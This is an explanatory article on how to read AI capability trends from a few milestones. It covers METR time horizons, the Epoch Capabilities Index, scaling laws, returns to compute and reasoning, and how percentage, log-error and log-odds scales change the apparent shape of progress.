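# Diminishing returns or accelerating gains in deep learning: how to read a capability trend from a few milestones

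## What steady, accelerating and levelling-off progress mean

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Researchers track its progress by giving successive systems the same tests and plotting the results by date. The path of these results over time is a *capability trend*. It usually has few points, because only a handful of systems a year beat all earlier ones. Each point is a *milestone*, a dated result such as a record score or the first success at a task.

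With so few data points, people can use the same results as evidence for opposite claims. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the University of Edinburgh's article *GPT-5* raised the question of whether AI had reached a plateau. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, found that the model was on trend. GPT-5 could complete tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 could, compared with a 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

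Those factors come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that times software experts on a set of programming tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors searching METR's widely followed chart of time horizons for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already believed.

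The data behind that chart allow more than one reading. METR sees exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took 15 record-setting models from METR's data and fitted an S-curve, which speeds up at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Their curve switches from speeding up to slowing down on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They wrote that the data alone cannot rule out either alternative. The next model released overshot their curve, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that called a slowdown too early.

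The debate was continuing in November 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew on a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic, where capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. She argued that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Two weeks later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that the best-known charts greatly overstate what AI does in real work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had found in its own internal use.

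People disagree about whether progress is accelerating partly because they dispute facts, such as how much a test score reveals about ordinary work, and partly because "accelerating" has at least two reasonable definitions. A trend can meet one definition and fail the other.

### Benchmarks, record models and reasoning models

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the results of different systems can be compared. A *record model* is one that scored higher than every earlier model when it was released. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses record models as its default data points, as METR does. Developers also release many small, cheap models that have no chance of setting a record, so an average over all releases would partly track how many small models came out that year. For example, GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5,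 scores almost 9 points lower on Epoch's index.

A *reasoning model* is one that its developer has trained to work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The label is a little loose and refers to a period as much as a technique. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used more computing power on each answer and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs).

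### Equal gains and equal ratios

Suppose someone records a measure once a year. Progress is *steady* if the measure gains the same amount every year, which makes the trend a straight line. Progress is *accelerating* if the yearly gain grows, and *levelling off* if the yearly gain shrinks towards zero.

If the trend is exponential, progress is steady when the measure grows by the same factor every year. Progress is accelerating when that factor increases, which is called *superexponential* growth. It is slowing, and perhaps levelling off, when the factor shrinks towards 1.

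In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus describes the METR chart as showing models that could manage one-minute tasks, then two-minute tasks, then four, then eight. The gains are 1, 2 and 4 minutes, so progress is accelerating by the straight-line definition, but it is steady by the exponential definition because the task length doubles each time.

The choice of axis determines which of these facts is easy to see. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, and the four points bend upwards. On a *log scale*, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 4 to 8. The four points then lie on a straight line, because their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3. METR's chart is usually drawn on a log scale, where a straight line already means exponential progress, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder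 to measure AI performance*. A new model above the line suggests even faster progress.

Other series give other combinations:

| Series | Gains | Ratios | On an ordinary axis | On a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 | steady | slowing |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | accelerating | steady |
| 1, 2, 6, 24 | 1, 4, 18 | 2, 3, 4 | accelerating | accelerating |
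| 1, 2, 2.5, 2.7 | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 2, 1.25, 1.08 | levelling off | levelling off |

One combination is missing, and it has to be. No rising series can accelerate on a log scale while it levels off on an ordinary axis. For a positive quantity $h$ that changes smoothly with time, the curvature of its logarithm is

$$(\ln h)'' = \frac{h''}{h} - \left(\frac{h'}{h}\right)^2 .$$

A claim that progress "is accelerating" is incomplete unless the axis is specified. Growth that accelerates on a log scale also accelerates on an ordinary axis, but growth that bends upwards on an ordinary axis may be steady or even slowing on a log scale. This is because the curvature on a log scale equals the ordinary curvature divided by the current value, minus the square of the proportional growth rate.

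A trend can slow down without levelling off. The series 1, 2, 3, 4 slows on a log scale, but if it continues it will pass any number. Levelling off, as people usually mean it, requires a ceiling. An S-curve has one, and its *inflection point* is where the gains on an ordinary axis stop growing and begin to shrink. For the symmetrical S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, this happens at half the height of the ceiling, so a trend past its inflection point may still have nearly half its climb ahead.

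A jump is also different from a change of pace. In the series 1, 2, 5, 6, the measure rises by 1, jumps by 3, then rises by 1 again. Someone who saw only the first three values would mistake the jump for an acceleration. Real trends can contain both. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off rise in performance and a faster rate of improvement afterwards.

### Doubling time

For exponential growth the natural way to state the pace is the *doubling time*, the time that a quantity takes to double. It is constant as long as the growth is steady. If progress accelerates, the doubling time shrinks, and if progress slows, it lengthens. With two milestones $h_1$ and $h_2$, separated by a time $\Delta t$, it is

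$$T = \frac{\Delta t}{\log_2 (h_2/h_1)} ,$$

that is, the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings. With more than two points, the usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms. METR's regression has the form $\log h = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d$, where $h$ is a model's time horizon and $d$ its release date. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is $\ln 2/\beta_1$.

The two factors for GPT-4 and GPT-5 make a good first exercise. At first sight an improvement of 36 times followed by one of only 25 times looks like diminishing returns. But the two improvements took different amounts of time. GPT-3 dates from May 2020 and GPT-4 from March 2023, about 33.5 months later. A factor of 36 is 5.2 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 6.5 months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 28.8 months, and a factor of 25 is 4.6 doublings, for a doubling time of 6.2 months. On this measure the pace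 hardly changed. (Three models give only two doubling times, so this is a check on one impression and says little about the trend as a whole.)

Small differences in doubling time make a large difference to yearly growth. A quantity that doubles every seven months, METR's long-run figure for the time horizon, grows 3.3-fold in a year. If it doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold, and if every three months, 16-fold. The Indian Express reports a shift of about that size, from seven months to between three and four, with the models of late 2025. That would be acceleration even by the stricter, log-scale definition, but the evidence is uncertain. According to Lee, one of the data points that contributed most to the impression of a faster pace was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 hours to 66.

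### Thirteen record models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and Epoch AI designed the scale so that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Steady progress on the ECI therefore means gaining the same number of points every year, as in the straight-line definition.

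Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. The scores are as of 1 September 2026, and the last column shows each model's gain over the previous record.

| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 |
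| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 |
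| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

The gains range from 0.29 to 6.03 points, and the time between records also varies widely. Over longer stretches, though, progress among the reasoning models looks steady on this scale. From o1-mini to GPT-5 the record rose by 13.36 points in 329 days, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 it rose by 12.48 points in 306 days, or 14.9 a year. A straight line that Epoch AI fitted to all 13 models has a slope of about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for a separate line through earlier models without reasoning.

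GPT-5, the model that prompted talk of a plateau, scored 150.00, almost exactly the 150.07 given by the fitted line. It scored nearly 24 points higher than the original GPT-4. Its gain over o3-pro was only 2.49 points, but o3-pro was then just two months old.

Progress that is steady on the ECI can be accelerating on another scale. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. If that held throughout, the 25.84 points between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 would amount to about five doublings, or a 36-fold increase in task length. The same 13 models would then form a straight line when plotted in ECI points and a steeply rising curve when plotted in hours.

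The record has changed since June. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026. The second score is above the earlier trend, though they add that it is just one data point. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index at about that time, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. That shift is larger than some of the gains in the table, so the newer scores can't simply be added to it.

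A verdict on whether a list like this one shows steady, accelerating or levelling-off progress depends on several choices, and the later ones make sense only once the earlier ones are settled:

1. Decide whether to measure progress per year or per unit of computing power.
2. Choose the scale, and find out whether it has a ceiling.
3. Set the rule for choosing milestones before looking at the trend.
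4. Work out how precisely the points fix the rate.
5. Compare several curves that could fit the points.
6. Test whether the pace has changed.
7. Look for the cause of a change only after finding one.

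## Progress per unit of computing power and progress per year

A list of record models can show diminishing returns and steady progress at once. *Returns to input* are the improvement from each extra unit of computing power, and *progress over time* is the improvement in each year. Developers multiply the computing power behind their best models every year, so yearly gains can stay steady even while each extra unit adds less than the one before.

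Computing power, or *compute*, here means the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, mostly during training. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How a scaling law works

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the best-known early ones. They trained language models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Their error score, the *loss*, is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. When data was plentiful and the model's size suited the budget,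 the loss followed a power law:

$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.05,$$

where $C$ is compute and $C_0$ is a constant. The relationship held while compute varied by a factor of 100 million.

Multiplying compute by any factor $g$ multiplies the error by $g^{-a}$, so ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11% regardless of the starting point. A developer can therefore train a few small models, extend the line through their results, and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

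The same formula makes the returns diminish. Its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dC} = -\frac{aL}{C},$$

so the benefit of one more unit shrinks as the compute already in use grows. At ten times the compute, an extra unit lowers the error by only about an eleventh as much. Halving the error takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute.

Now suppose that compute grows by the same factor $g$ every year. After $t$ years the error is $g^{-at}$ times what it was at the start, so it falls by the same percentage each year:

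| Growth in compute per year | Fall in error per year | Years to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.4% | 20 |
| 3-fold | 5.3% | 12.6 |
| 5-fold | 7.7% | 8.6 |
| 10-fold | 10.9% | 6.0 |

Returns to compute still diminish. If compute grows fivefold each year, the 7.7% reduction in error in the fifth year takes 625 times as much additional compute as the same reduction in the first. If compute grew by a fixed amount each year instead, the trend would flatten quickly. Going from one unit of compute to two lowers the error by 3.4%, but going from ten to eleven lowers it by only 0.5%.

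A steady yearly trend is therefore no evidence against diminishing returns, and a slowing one is no proof that returns have got worse, since developers may simply have added compute more slowly. (A fall of 7.7% may also sound unimpressive, but small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks that a model can complete.)

### The error that compute cannot remove

Kaplan and colleagues' formula lets the error shrink towards zero, although they noted that it would have to flatten out before then. A sentence can usually continue in more than one way, so even an ideal model would sometimes guess wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a constant for this irreducible error. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

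$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the floor. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third.

The return on training compute depends on how developers divide it between model size and data. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on less data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly for size, with a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher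 on a wide range of tests using the same compute, though Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

The choice of floor also affects how severe the diminishing returns look. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, so the total loss fell by 3%, but the part above the floor fell by 19%. With the best balance of model size and data, the fitted values imply that the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The million-fold figure is correct for the 2020 formula, but it refers to the total loss and assumes no floor.

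A measure with a floor must eventually level off. This floor limits how well a model can predict the next token of human text, but it does not directly limit how hard a task the model can complete. The fitted line also may not hold outside the range of the experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

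### A warning about cost

The most prominent argument that diminishing returns would stop progress was about money. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) collected 1,058 papers in five areas, including translation and image recognition, and compared each system's performance with the compute it used. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, compute had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate takes $2^9$, or 512, times the compute. The paper's theoretical minimum was the fourth power, or 16 times. The ninth-power estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from the 7th power to nearly the 14th, or from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute.

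They then projected the cost of future milestones. Cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost some $100 billion, even on the more optimistic of their two curves. Reaching 1% would cost about $10²⁰, far more than the world economy produces in a year. They didn't expect anyone to spend this, and concluded that progress along existing lines was becoming unsustainable and that researchers would need much more efficient methods. The four researchers made the same argument for a wider audience in a 2021 article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*.

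The projections were very sensitive to the exponent. The 100,000-fold figure matches an exponent of about 14, which Thompson and colleagues got from a cruder measure of compute, based on what hardware each team used and how long they used it. With the exponent of 9, the same target needs about a 1,800-fold increase in compute.

Costs at the frontier climbed steeply, and developers paid them. The cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

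The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which combined token prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* attributes roughly a 3-fold yearly fall to better algorithms, after excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and, as far as possible, competition between sellers. The cost of running a whole benchmark still stayed flat or rose, because developers used the savings for larger models and longer reasoning.

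Thompson and colleagues were right that frontier systems would become far more expensive and that methods would have to improve, but they underestimated how much developers would pay. Their fits describe systems from before 2020, so they do not forecast the reasoning models that set today's records.

### Returns to reasoning

Reasoning models use compute in two further ways. Developers use it for reinforcement learning after *pre-training*, the long first stage of learning to predict text. Users use *inference compute* every time a model works out an answer, and longer reasoning takes more of it. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord says that the growth of pre-training has stalled and that these two uses have replaced it since late 2024.

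Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also produced one of the least favourable estimates of the returns. His October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, draws on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. They plot accuracy on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times more compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

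Ord argues that models improved quickly despite the poor returns because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. When it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once it equals the pre-training compute, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by a million. He concluded that further gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every use.

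Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the numbers. OpenAI removed the values from the compute axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, at much smaller scale than o1, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with compute under a newer training method as under an older one. The cost of reaching a given score also falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that such falls may look larger on benchmarks than in ordinary work, because small models trained on the output of larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

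The ECI record rose as fast after GPT-5 as before it, so the end of easy gains that Ord expected had not visibly slowed progress by June 2026. This doesn't refute his ratio of 10,000 to 100, because higher spending, longer reasoning or better methods could each have kept the yearly trend going despite poor returns on computing power.

### Separating compute from better methods

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher because it used a better method with the same amount of compute. Most record-setting models use both more compute and better methods, so researchers need a way to hold one constant to separate their effects.

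Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the statistical approach behind the ECI and used it for this purpose. They modelled a system's capability as

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{compute}) + b .$$

The constant $k$ gives the return to compute, and $b$ represents the quality of the methods. With the logarithm, as with the power law, every doubling of compute adds the same amount, although each doubling takes twice as much compute as the last.

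They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models and got an average of 0.168. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same data and methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. They then calculated $b$ for each frontier model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, every year.

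With compute growing fivefold a year, the two parts add up to

$$0.168 \times \ln 5 + 0.297 \approx 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.57$$

units a year. The measured trend was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Going by the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, 0.55 units is roughly 12 or 13 ECI points. On this estimate, then, compute and better methods contributed about equally.

The match looks like a confirmation of the split, but it isn't one. Ho and colleagues calculated $b$ as whatever capability remains after subtracting the part due to compute. A smaller $k$ automatically leaves a larger $b$, and the total hardly changes, as their estimates for the separate generations show:

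| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | From compute (*k* ln 5) | From methods | Sum | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20-fold |

Compute's share ranges from a third to more than half. With the statistical error included, the yearly fall in compute needed could be from 1-fold, meaning no improvement in methods, to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. For comparison, Thompson and colleagues had estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute on ImageNet, or about 2.2-fold a year.

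A deeper problem, which more data of the same kind wouldn't solve, is that the formula assumes a better method helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption on small language models. They first replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same error. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

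Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a log scale. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. But if it is even roughly right, part of what looks like progress in methods appears only because developers kept adding compute, and the two terms in Ho and colleagues' sum aren't independent. Ho and colleagues recognised this possibility but, lacking data, assumed that the terms were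 independent.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, it found 4.4-fold growth a year, most of it from higher spending.

Two trends roughly account for the fivefold figure. Training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. Their product is 5.2, so most of the growth again came from higher spending.

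Companies' accounts show the same expansion. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the later sum went to training, research and internal use, up roughly fivefold from $1.20 billion a year earlier. Much of that money may have gone to experiments rather than to the final training of any model.

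OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of 2025 the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from 100,000 two years earlier. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount.

The world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly, roughly threefold in 2025. Leading developers could outpace it by taking a larger share, since the five with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples, hold about 80% of it within five years, which leaves little room to increase their share further. After that,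 fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

### What a slowdown in compute would do to the yearly trend

If compute stopped growing, the effect on capability would depend on whether better methods need more compute. In Ho and colleagues' formula they don't, so capability would still rise by 0.30 units a year, a little over half the current pace.

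Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute for those experiments limits how fast they find them. Progress in algorithms then settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen a doubling time of 7 months to 14.

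Applying both assumptions to the numbers above gives these yearly gains in capability, in Ho and colleagues' units:

| Growth in compute per year | If methods improve regardless | If methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (trend since 2020) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 2-fold | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 1.49-fold (flat spending, better chips) | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| none | 0.30 | 0 |

If yearly growth in computing power slowed from fivefold to threefold, about the rate at which the world's stock of computing power grew in 2025, the yearly gain in capability would fall by between 15% and 32%. That would be a real slowdown, but it could be hard to see in a dozen record models.

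*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result for the last row in a different way. In its extreme case, algorithmic improvements raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stagnates if compute stops growing.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under their model, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These dates depend on the assumption that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, not the labour of researchers or AI systems. If AI systems can speed up that search without much more compute, the delays would be shorter.

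The experimental support is also modest. Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of the model, that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute when methods stay the same. Within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation, though the trend flattened somewhat among the largest models. They didn't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two model families and the flattening suggests that the relationship may not be linear.

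We can't tell slower growth in compute from falling returns on it without knowing how much compute went into each record model, and developers now rarely publish this. Epoch AI has only limited data on the training of leading closed models after early 2025, so for most of the 13 record reasoning models, the yearly trend is much better documented than the return on compute.

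## Choosing the scale: how the unit of measurement shapes the curve

Even with good data for every year, the shape of a trend depends on the unit on the vertical axis. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions on a benchmark correctly, its successor 95%, and the next model 97.5%. The gains are 5 percentage points and then 2.5, which looks like levelling off. But it is also correct to say that the error rate halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which looks like steady progress.

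### Percentages, errors and odds

A percentage score can't pass 100, so its gains must eventually shrink however fast the models improve. Sarah Constantin overlooked this at first in *performance trends in ai* (2017), a blog post comparing progress in games, vision, speech and language. She wrote that image recognition was slowing down, then added a correction at the top of the post. On a plot of the negative logarithm of the error rate, the same ImageNet competition results had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

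On this *log-error* scale, every halving of the error rate is an equal step, but not every curve becomes straight. For MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, Constantin listed error rates of 0.7–0.8% in 1998, 0.4% within five years and 0.21% within twenty. The first halving took about five years and the second about fifteen.

Log error stretches the top of the range but leaves the bottom squeezed together. The *log-odds* scale treats both ends alike. For a success rate $p$, the odds are successes divided by failures, and the log-odds are

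$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, and 88% has 2. These are equal steps because each multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Chess ratings work the same way. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially.

Here are three series of scores, with the size of each step on the three scales:

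| Scores | Percentage points | Log error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 4% | 1, 2 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.71 |
| 50%, 73%, 88% | 23, 15 | 0.62, 0.81 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| 90%, 95%, 97.5% | 5, 2.5 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.75, 0.72 |

The scores 50%, 73% and 88% slow down in percentage points, speed up in log error and stay steady in log-odds.

All three scales can mislead if the real floor and ceiling aren't 0 and 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Suppose the highest possible score is 97%, and three successive models score 90%, 93.5% and 95.25%. Each model after the first halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, but the apparent error rates are 10%, 6.5% and 4.75%. Even a log-error plot would show a slowdown caused entirely by errors in the answer key.

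### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in task length

Error rates matter most when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half gives the task length at 50% success:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success |
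|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The last improvement in the table adds 0.09 percentage points but multiplies the length by ten. Close to 100%, $H$ is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. If 90%, 95% and 97.5% were accuracies per step, $H$ for those three models would be about 7, 14 and 27 steps. Their progress slows when measured in percentage points, is steady in log error, and accelerates in steps.

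*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short-task benchmarks can make progress falsely appear to slow. For task length to keep doubling from a single step, accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Someone who plotted only the accuracies would see gains of 21, 13, 8, 4 and 2 points, and might reasonably conclude that returns were diminishing.

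The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that a model never repairs a mistake. To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a very easy task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

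Seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families were tested without being allowed to reason first. All except the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, a difference that a one-step test would have missed almost completely.

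Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues found one reason by replacing the models' earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

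In a final experiment, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5 would be 99.99% accurate on each step and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%, so a difference of 0.18 percentage points per step would produce an 18-fold difference in length.

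This is good evidence that near-perfect scores can hide large differences in reliability. It is weaker evidence about real projects, where the number of steps depends on the plan and a model can often notice and undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their economic argument also depends on the unit. They reason that because employers often pay people for their time, the length of task a model can complete may reflect its economic value better than its score on short questions does.

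### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

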